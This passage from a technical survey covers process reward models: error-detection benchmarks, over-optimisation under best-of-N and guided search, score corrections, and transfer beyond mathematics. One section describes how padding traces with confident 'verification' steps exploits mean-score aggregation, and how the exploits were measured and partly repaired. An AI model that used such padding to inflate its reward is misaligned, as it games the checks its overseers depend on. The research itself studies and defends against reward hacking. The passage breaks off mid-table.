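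A more direct approach is to plant particular kinds of mistake and see which ones a PRM finds. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce eight kinds of error into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. They added a ninth category of different correct solutions to the same problem. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

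Song and colleagues combine a model's F1 score on correct steps with its F1 score on wrong ones into a single score, on which random guessing gets 50. The table shows their results for people and for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the editing test.

| What the PRM has to recognise | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 49.0 | 56.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 55.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
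| A missing condition or premise | 57.6 | 60.9 | 81.6 |
| A rule that doesn't apply here | 66.3 | 67.7 | 81.3 |
| A contradiction between steps | 67.3 | 67.1 | 85.0 |
| A subtly altered statement | 69.1 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| A false statement | 71.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| A false statement made confidently | 78.5 | 69.9 | 86.1 |
| Several correct solutions | 99.7 | 93.2 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 65.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |

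Both PRMs do clearly better than chance at detecting steps that contain something false, including when the false statement is made confidently. The Qwen PRM did better on confident false statements than on any other kind of error. This is difficult to explain if PRMs respond only to how a solution sounds.

PRMs do much worse when a solution contains no false statements. If a solution omits a necessary condition, every remaining sentence can be true and the argument still fails, so a PRM has to identify what is missing. This is closer to checking logic than spotting a wrong number is. Apart from circular reasoning, omitted conditions also show the largest gap to human performance among the real logical faults. The low scores for unnecessary steps are less damaging, because such steps are still correct and the Qwen PRM was trained to find errors, so accepting them is consistent with its labels.

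The high scores in the row for correct solutions don't show much skill either. Those traces contain no errors, so a PRM that approved everything would score very well. Many PRMs tend towards approving everything. For example, an RLHFlow PRM accepted 95.0% of the correct steps in PRMBench and 87.0% of the wrong ones.

Some PRMs also find late errors more easily than early ones. Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B became gradually more accurate as the error moved towards the end of the trace, while the accuracy of general-purpose commercial models stayed about the same. Reordering also hurt Math-Shepherd's scores more than those of the other PRMs, so its scores seem to depend on a step's position as well as its content.

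General-purpose language models prompted to check each step were not much better overall than the PRMs in the table when the benchmark appeared in January 2025. A Gemini 2.0 model with extended reasoning had the best score, 68.8, which o1-mini matched on a smaller sample of 394 problems. Both were better than the PRMs at finding unnecessary steps. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model could judge steps. They are still relevant to the older open PRMs, which many reward hacking experiments used.

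Across seven PRMs, skill at finding these errors had almost no relation to skill at selecting answers. Song and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.05 between PRMBench score and accuracy in best-of-8 selection. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than guessing, but the answers it selected were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the Qwen PRM. All seven selection accuracies were between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small chance differences could easily have changed their order. The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' point that best-of-N tests can overrate a PRM, but it doesn't establish that detecting errors is useless for selection.

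## Can selection and search exploit step scores without any training?

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, optimises the PRM's score without changing the policy. As N grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that the PRM overrates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, so if results get worse as N grows, scoring errors are the cause.

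### How strongly does best-of-N optimise?

Researchers measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers away from the policy's own. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm. To derive this, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer, and assume that no two answers tie. For a single sampled answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner among N answers, u has the probability density N·uᴺ⁻¹, because the other N − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) over winners, or log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula.

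The divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It depends only on the number of candidates, so a poor scorer moves the output as far as a good one, but not necessarily towards better answers.

### The over-optimisation curve for outcome models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of this question, selected the highest-scoring summary from up to 2,048 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, quality fell much sooner when the score was ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when it came from a learned reward model.

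Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then measured the effect systematically for outcome models that score replies to general instructions. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used the proxies to select answers. With d = √KL, the gold score of the selected answers followed the curve

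R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

The constructed example below uses α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
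| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates, and the decline is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In this example, the gain would not disappear completely until about 24 million candidates.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

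Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of any increase in the proxy score reflects higher quality, however large N becomes. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be worse than this, for example because they are largest on unusual answers. PRM errors may well be largest there, since PRMs learn from a limited range of traces.

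Later theory also indicates that more candidates can do harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much true reward best-of-N can lose compared with a better policy. One term in the bound is √(N·ε²), where ε² measures the reward model's error, so four times as many candidates double that term. The guarantee weakens as N grows, but a particular reward model may do much better than the bound.

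*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a less greedy method, weighted selection, which picks an answer at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). A smaller τ favours the top scores more strongly. In the earlier example, half of the traces are sound and score 0.90, one in a hundred is flawed but scores 0.95, and the rest score low. Best-of-100 selected a sound trace only 37% of the time. With τ = 0.05, weighted selection from a large sample would choose a sound trace about 95% of the time, because overrated traces are rare and each has only 2.7 times the weight of a sound one. When the scores are right, however, weighted selection misses the best answer more often than best-of-N does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) discusses several such attempts to reduce over-optimisation.

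*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 candidates. But the limit probably varies by scorer, since extra samples hurt Lightman and colleagues' ORM on easy problems but not their PRM.

### What happens when a PRM guides the search?

Best-of-N uses the scores once, after the policy has finished writing, while guided search uses them after every step. In beam search, a common form of guided search, the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial traces at each step and deletes the rest.

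Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling the same number of complete traces. They used two 7-billion-parameter policies and PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd data. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished trace is correct.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of plain sampling with one finished trace per problem. By 16 traces it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The reversal was larger on MATH, where problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 in difficulty. The table shows the coverage of PRM-guided search minus that of plain sampling, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy.

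| MATH level | 1 finished trace | 32 finished traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The deficit was slightly larger on unfamiliar problems. Leaving level 4 out of the training data increased the deficit on that level from 43.8 to 46.1 points, and leaving out level 5 increased the deficit there from 37.8 to 39.1. Search performed this badly even though it generated eight candidate steps for every partial trace it kept.

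To find the cause, Yu and colleagues tested the first selection on its own, with up to 256 candidates. They counted a partial trace as viable if at least one of several sampled continuations reached the right answer. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one viable trace, but the PRM's success at keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell. Plain sampling never discards a partial trace, so it can't lose a viable one this way.

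Coverage favours plain sampling because a problem counts as solved if even one of 32 traces is correct. Someone still has to find that trace, which is hard without an answer check. The PRMs were also weak by current standards, since PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd labels miss most errors in hard solutions. A better PRM might keep its advantage for longer.

### How errors build up over many steps

A search that deletes every viable partial trace usually can't recover. Suppose a search has a 97% chance of keeping at least one viable trace at each step. If the steps are independent, it has a 74% chance of still having one after 10 steps, but only a 40% chance after 30. Keeping more traces helps, unless the PRM makes the same mistake about all the viable ones.

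Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give a formal version of this argument. They assume that a set of candidate steps includes one unlike the PRM's training data with probability ε, that the PRM then picks the wrong candidate with a probability of at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. After T steps, the expected loss is at least

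T · ε · ρ · Δ.

For ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is 5 percentage points after 10 steps and 15 points after 30. The loss can't keep growing in proportion to the number of steps, because the chance of success can't fall below zero. A second wrong choice also adds no loss if the first already ruined the trace.

Their experiments provide indirect evidence that a weak PRM does more damage when it guides each step of the search. They tested five policies on 500 MATH problems with 4 to 256 candidates and measured the accuracy of the selected answer. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, accuracy averages 57.4% for beam search and 61.4% for best-of-N. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, beam search does better, at 68.8% compared with 65.7% for best-of-N. Step-by-step guidance therefore seems worthwhile only if the PRM is accurate enough on the policy's partial traces.

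### Removing misleading features from the score

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to correct the scores without retraining the policy or the PRM. In one of their examples, a PRM gives 0.973 to a step that requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy. They attribute such scores to features unrelated to correctness, like step length or stock phrases. Policies often produce these features, and labellers may have tended to approve steps that have them, so the PRM learned to reward them.

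Song, Song and colleagues first looked for these features in the PRM's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a step. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on 18,000 traces. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and selected the features whose average activation in those steps differed most clearly from their average in all other steps.

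To remove a feature's influence, they use a backdoor adjustment, a technique from causal inference that averages over a misleading variable. They set the feature to each of its typical values in turn, let the PRM compute a score each time, and average the scores according to how common each value is in the data:

adjusted score = Σ_z (score with the feature set to z) × P(z).

In the constructed example below, the feature is present in 30% of steps. The wrong step has the feature and the correct step doesn't.

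| Step | Original score | Score without the feature | Score with the feature | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.705 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.854 |

The wrong step has the higher original score because it contains the feature. After the adjustment, the correct step ranks first.

Song, Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores in beam search with two PRMs and three policies. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved for all twelve combinations of PRM, policy and dataset, by 0.3 to 3.6 points.

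The adjustment lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average, so many of them probably still scored highly. But even a small reduction can change the choice between candidates with similar scores. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from merely disturbing the PRM.

The selected features may still be related to correctness. The comparison group contained all other steps, including wrong steps with low scores. A feature could therefore have been selected because it is associated with high scores in general, or because it marks a difficult topic on which the policy makes more mistakes. The experiments also kept the policies fixed, and a policy trained on the adjusted scores might learn to exploit other features that the PRM overrates.

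### Checking how certain the PRM is

Song, Ma and colleagues propose a tree search that tries to detect unreliable PRM scores. In one search on a MATH problem, the Math-Shepherd PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. They scored both steps repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the scores was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

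The search scores each candidate seven times in this way and treats a large spread in the scores as a sign that the step is unlike the PRM's training data. If an uncertain candidate might be as good as the best certain one, the search scores it more times. It then generates more continuations from candidates with higher average scores. In a second version, a small network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search. Extra scoring adds fairly little time, since writing one step took about as long as 18 scoring passes, and the comparisons with other methods account for it.

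Across fifteen combinations of policy and PRM on the 500 MATH problems, accuracy averaged 68.8% for the best earlier method, 70.6% for the version with fixed settings and 72.4% for the learned version. (The paper's text gives 73.7% for the learned version, but its fifteen results average 72.4%.) Removing the uncertainty estimate from the fixed version lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for a Llama policy with the Math-Shepherd PRM and by 2.1 points for a Qwen policy with the Qwen PRM.

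Song, Ma and colleagues also prove that the loss can grow more slowly than the number of steps T, roughly as √(T log T), if the program scores candidates more often at later steps. But the proof assumes that the average over all the randomly altered PRMs equals the true reward. That assumption excludes the most worrying case, in which every version overrates the same kind of step, as Choudhury's separately trained PRMs apparently did. Versions that share an error can agree closely, so a small spread in their scores doesn't show that a score is right, though a large spread is still a useful warning.

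### Why padding raises the mean

A trace can also gain from the aggregation rule when every individual score is reasonable. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, work out the effect of adding steps to the end of a trace. Suppose the trace has k steps with mean score r̄, and the m added steps have mean score ū. The original scores sum to k·r̄ and the new ones to m·ū, so the mean changes by

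(k·r̄ + m·ū)/(k + m) − r̄ = [m/(k + m)] · (ū − r̄).

Adding steps to a solution raises its mean step score whenever the added steps average above the old mean. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, because the new minimum is the smaller of the old minimum and the lowest added score. Both results assume that the earlier scores stay the same, which is true for a PRM that reads only the text up to the step it is scoring.

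The trace from the first section had scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mistake in the third step. If the policy adds four harmless steps that score 0.95 each, the mean rises from 0.70 to 0.825, even though the mistake remains. With twelve such steps, the mean would reach 0.89. The minimum stays at 0.2 in both cases.

Shihab and Afrin then searched for edits that exploit real PRMs. They started from correct traces and counted an edit as an exploit if it made the final answer wrong and raised the trace's score by any amount. They used five kinds of edit, such as adding confident "verification" steps or repeating the wrong answer, each at five strengths. They tried 45 edits per trace for each aggregation rule.

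| PRM and problems | Traces | Exploits under the mean | Exploits under the minimum | Largest gain under the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | 107 | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | 82 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow PRM, GSM8K | 107 | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

These are counts of edits, and one problem can account for several. When the Qwen PRM's step scores were averaged, 16.8% of the GSM8K problems had at least one exploit, but only 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1.

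Using the minimum step score made exploits on MATH-500 much smaller but didn't eliminate them, and the largest gain was 0.020. Gains were still possible because every edit also changes the final answer. If the step with the answer had the lowest score, rewriting it could raise the minimum.

The RLHFlow PRM had far more exploits, but none gained more than 0.005. Such small gains don't necessarily make it safer, because an RLHFlow PRM's scores barely tracked correctness in the earlier test by Shihab, Afrin and colleagues.

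A control experiment on the Qwen PRM showed that the padding doesn't need to be deceptive. Shihab and Afrin replaced the persuasive edits with five kinds of mechanical edit that also changed the final number. One kind added empty filler, one restated the goal, and three only corrupted the trace, for example by deleting a step. When step scores were averaged, all 47 exploits came from the two kinds that added text.

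### Repairing the PRM with known exploits

Shihab and Afrin also tried to repair the Qwen PRM. They collected 20 exploits from 53 GSM8K problems and fine-tuned the PRM to score each edited trace below its correct original by a margin. A second part of the training objective kept the scores of ordinary traces close to their old values. They ran a new search on 54 other problems before and after the repair.

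The share of problems with an exploit fell from 14.8% (8 of 54) to between 3.7% and 7.4% (2 to 4 of 54), depending on the training run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst remaining exploit was still more than half as strong as the worst one before the repair. The repaired PRM was better at ranking correct traces above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities of correctness because it now scored both kinds of trace too highly.

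The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the strongest exploit of each kind and strength, but the variety this should add to the training set did not matter for the repair. Fine-tuning left exploits on only 2 of the 54 problems whether the attacks were generated randomly, found by trying every kind and strength, or limited to the strongest. Further training on ordinary traces alone changed nothing, so the adversarial examples caused the improvement.

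All 20 exploits used for the main repair added verification steps, so the experiment can't show whether the repair protects against other kinds of exploit. A test with new wording was also uninformative, because the new wording worked on only 3.7% of the problems even before the repair.

### Why fixing most known failures may not help

Shihab and Afrin prove that fixing 90% of known failures does not guarantee that the worst remaining one shrinks by about 90%. Suppose there are 100 kinds of exploit and each can raise the score by 0.3. Removing 99 of them cuts the average gain from 0.3 to 0.003, but the worst is still 0.3. The same argument works for any share below 100%.

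They illustrate this with a simulated set of 576 kinds of exploit of varying severity. Increasing the share that was perfectly repaired from 55% to 82% did not reduce the severity of the worst remaining exploit. With 96% repaired, the worst remaining exploit still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

This matters for selection and search because both look for the highest score, and so favour whichever remaining exploit raises it most. Exploits therefore don't turn up at random, and their average severity is not a good guide.

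To limit the worst case, we need to know how similar the untested attacks are to the tested ones. If no tested attack gains more than ε after the repair, every possible attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, and the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can gain more than ε + L·r. Shihab and Afrin could not establish this bound for a real PRM because they would need a distance measure that covers every way of rewriting a trace.

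## Does a process reward model trained on mathematics work in other subjects?

A PRM can mis-score a trace because it differs from the PRM's training data, even if nobody has optimised the trace against the PRM. Most public PRMs were trained on solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, but developers also want to use them on harder problems, with newer policies and in other subjects. Each of these changes can affect how much reasoning goes into one step, what knowledge is needed to judge it, what counts as an error, and what sound reasoning usually looks like.

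| Change | Size of a step | Knowledge needed | What counts as an error | Surface patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | similar, but traces are longer | more advanced methods | the same | mostly the same |
| A different policy | may change a lot | the same | the same | change with the policy's style |
| Code | a line, a function or a sentence of planning | programming languages and libraries | code that does the wrong thing when it runs | partly shared |
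| Law, history, philosophy | a sentence or paragraph of argument | facts that the question doesn't supply | false facts, misapplied rules, weak arguments | mostly different |

An arithmetic step such as "7 × 6 = 48" contains everything needed to see that it is wrong. A legal answer might include the step "The buyer and seller agreed orally on the sale of the land, so the contract is enforceable." This is fluent and the conclusion seems to follow, but common-law countries generally require contracts for the sale of land to be in writing. Nothing in the text shows the mistake, so a PRM can catch it only if it has learned the rule.

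### Harder problems in the same subject

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well PRMs find errors as mathematics problems get harder. They collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to mark the first wrong step. They kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions.

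The table shows F1 scores on problems from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The two PRMs from 2025 were added later, and their scores come from a survey by a different research group, Zheng and colleagues.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
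| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| ActPRM-X (2025) | 82.7 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 67.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every model scores lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The Skywork PRM drops by about 50 points, the two later PRMs by about 16 each, and o1-mini by 11. The Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K did best on GSM8K, although its labels cover only MATH problems, so moving to easier problems seems to do little harm.

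Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, list the two accuracies behind each F1 score, which show that the PRMs fail in different ways. The PRM trained on PRM800K found 48.0% of the errors on MATH but only 35.7% on OlympiadBench, where it still accepted 87.3% of the sound solutions. The Skywork PRM's error detection fell from 43.8% on MATH to 17.9% on OlympiadBench, and the share of sound solutions it accepted also fell, from 69.2% to 31.9%.

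The Skywork result may partly reflect how the test turned scores into verdicts. This PRM estimates the chance of success, and the ProcessBench team called a step wrong if its score fell below a threshold chosen to work best on GSM8K. On an olympiad problem, even a sound step may leave the policy with a low chance of success and so score below the threshold. A threshold fitted to harder problems might recover some of the loss.

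Longer solutions also make the task harder. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. A PRM that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps would accept about 86% of sound five-step solutions but only 76% of nine-step ones.

Difficulty also affects the labels that PRMs learn from. The annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labels tend to count such steps as good, so they probably become less reliable as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason why PRMs trained on these labels generalise poorly. The PRM trained on human labels held up much better than Math-Shepherd, but it also started from a stronger mathematical model.

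The benchmark's labels may also be less reliable on hard problems. The first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, and they needed reference solutions to work confidently. Less reliable labels can't explain most of the PRMs' decline, because o1-mini was scored against the same labels and its score fell far less.

Progress among small PRMs has slowed since early 2025. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still has the best overall ProcessBench score in its comparison, although the paper's new method beats it by 4.2% on MATH. The paper attributes the Qwen model's lead to additional large-scale step labels.

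### A different policy's style

Policies can approach the same problem in quite different styles, and a PRM trained on only one style may misjudge the others, even though the mathematics and the standard for an error are the same. Zhu and colleagues give a problem in which someone adds five numbers in pairs, lists the sums, and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tried possibilities and got it wrong.

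The policy's ability matters as well as its style. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes a PRM that learned from a weak Mistral model's traces and was less helpful on another policy's answers. The paper suggests that the PRM had learned to penalise steps that the weak model couldn't finish. In a test with a much stronger policy, a PRM trained on a weaker model's traces still improved selection, but the experimenters also saw reward hacking.

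Policies also divide their solutions into steps differently. PRMs usually treat a blank line as the end of a step, and ProcessBench found that some solutions had many short, incomplete steps while others packed several ideas into one paragraph. These differences affect the score of the whole trace as well as the judgement of each step. If the step scores are multiplied, an argument written in ten steps that each score 0.95 gets 0.60, while the same argument written in two such steps gets 0.90.

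Zheng and colleagues removed this problem from ProcessBench by having a Qwen model reinsert the blank lines at more regular intervals. ProcessBench scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a PRM handles an unfamiliar step size, and a developer who scores raw traces may get worse results.

### Giving the PRM similar examples

Zhu and colleagues tried to help a PRM handle unfamiliar problems and styles by showing it labelled examples. Their RetrievalPRM uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors, to find the questions closest to the current one in a pool taken from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. It then places these questions and their labelled solutions at the start of the prompt.

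The program then searches the solutions to the closest questions for steps that resemble the one it has to score. Searching all steps at once would be slower, and it could return misleading matches because the letter p, for example, may stand for a prime number in one solution and a probability in another. The prompt also includes an instruction for the PRM to ignore examples that don't help.

The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench with different parts of the method removed.

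| Examples retrieved | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Questions and steps | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The full method averages 65.8, compared with 56.5 for the earlier Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K. Of that 9.3-point gain, 5.9 points come from retrieval, since the version without it is already 3.4 points ahead.

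Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their PRM's lead over earlier PRMs is greatest on the hardest problems, but retrieval helped most on GSM8K, where it added 9.0 points. The PRM's training data contains no GSM8K problems, but the retrieval pool does, so the method seems to work best when the pool contains close matches. The pool contains no olympiad collection, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is small. They also note that two questions can be worded alike but need different mathematics.

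RetrievalPRM is also stricter. On OlympiadBench it found 56.0% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the earlier Qwen PRM, but it accepted only 65.2% of the sound solutions, compared with 87.3%. Its F1 score is higher because its two rates are closer together. A developer who used RetrievalPRM to train a policy would reward fewer flawed solutions but would penalise about a third of the sound ones.

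### From mathematics to code

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence of transfer to another subject. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on mathematics and one on programming problems, and used each to choose among answers to programming problems. The table gives average accuracy on four code benchmarks, calculated from the results for each benchmark.

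| Policy | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve combinations of policy and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. Its advantage over a majority vote shrank from 4.7 points with the weakest policy to 1.1 with QwQ, a model trained to reason at length.

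The mathematics PRM may have tied with the code PRM only because the code PRM was a weaker model trained on less clean labels. The mathematics labels came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and Chen and colleagues kept only steps on which several language models agreed about the error. For code, language models both wrote and labelled the reasoning. The mathematics PRM still beat the majority vote, so at least some of what it learned is useful for code.

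### From mathematics to law and history

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in fourteen subject categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the PRMs chose among their final answers by weighted majority vote. Each solution votes for its final answer, weighted by its lowest step score. If three solutions with weight 0.3 choose A and two with weight 0.8 choose B, B wins by 1.6 to 0.9.

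They also built VersaPRM, a PRM for all these subjects, using synthetic labels. They trained it on the 84,000 traces that Forbes and colleagues later re-ranked. The same Llama model generated these traces, up to 16 per question, for MMLU-Pro questions outside the test set. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then checked each trace for its first bad step. Steps before it counted as good, and the labelling program discarded everything after it. About 44% of the traces had no bad step.

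The judge model saw the correct answer and a written definition of a good step. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample of traces from 30 questions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the judge's verdicts that a trace was sound and 70% of its verdicts that a trace contained an error, and they estimate that about 75% of the traces have correct labels. When they withheld the answer and the definitions, agreement on the sound traces fell to 7%. The judge evidently could not assess these traces well without that help, so subjects without an answer key would be much harder to label.

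Like the instructions for PRM800K, the definitions penalize steps that are hard to check, including any that need an obscure reference. A sound argument in law or history may depend on such a reference.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary majority vote over 16 traces. The Qwen and Llama PRMs were both trained on PRM800K.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen PRM | Llama PRM | VersaPRM |
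|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
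| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |

(The abstract gives the Qwen PRM's gain in law as 1.3 points, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

The mathematics PRMs help in physics and chemistry, where many answers involve calculation, and add almost nothing in history, philosophy or psychology. Each subject has at most 150 test questions, so a difference of one point is one or two questions. VersaPRM's 7.9-point gain in law corresponds to about eleven questions, and its small gain in history to about two.

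A weighted vote also hides how badly a PRM performs, because a PRM that gives every trace the same score still matches the ordinary majority vote. Best-of-N relies on the PRM's scores alone to choose a trace. Under best-of-N, the public mathematics PRMs failed to beat the majority vote outside mathematics, even in related subjects, but VersaPRM still beat it.

VersaPRM was trained on questions from every subject in the test, in the same format and with traces from the same policy. Its results therefore show that labels from a subject help a PRM in that subject, but they don't measure how well it would do in a new one. To check whether VersaPRM had merely learned the question format, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions and another on an equally large random selection from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed selection did better in mathematics and in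 the other subjects, so the variety of subjects seems to matter.

Zeng and colleagues left using VersaPRM in reinforcement learning to later work, and the re-ranking test by Forbes and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about using its raw scores for that purpose.

### Scoring whether a step follows

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid depending on each subject's facts by training the PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous one. This PRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary PRM reads the question and all the steps so far.

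GPT-4o mini relabeled the VersaPRM traces under new criteria, which count a step as bad if it contains a false statement, misreads the problem, doesn't follow logically, or leads away from the solution. It found an error in 24.7% of the traces previously counted as fully correct. In 57.0% of the traces that already had a bad step, it placed the first error earlier. The new labels are stricter, but these figures don't show that they are more accurate.

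Across nine subjects unrelated to mathematics, a weighted vote with ContextPRM was 6.5 points more accurate than a majority vote. The gain was 2.2 points with VersaPRM and 0.5 with mathematics PRMs. In mathematics, ContextPRM was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. VersaPRM's gain outside mathematics is uncertain, because the *ContextPRM* paper elsewhere gives it as 2.7 points and Zeng and colleagues reported 3.3, but ContextPRM's gain is much larger than any of these figures.

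Outside mathematics, the method's new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by only 0.8 points, and its shorter input alone by only 1.1. Using both improved on VersaPRM by 4.3 points.

The researchers also trained separate PRMs on single subjects and tested each across the range of subjects. These are the average gains over a majority vote that they report:

| Training subject | Average gain |
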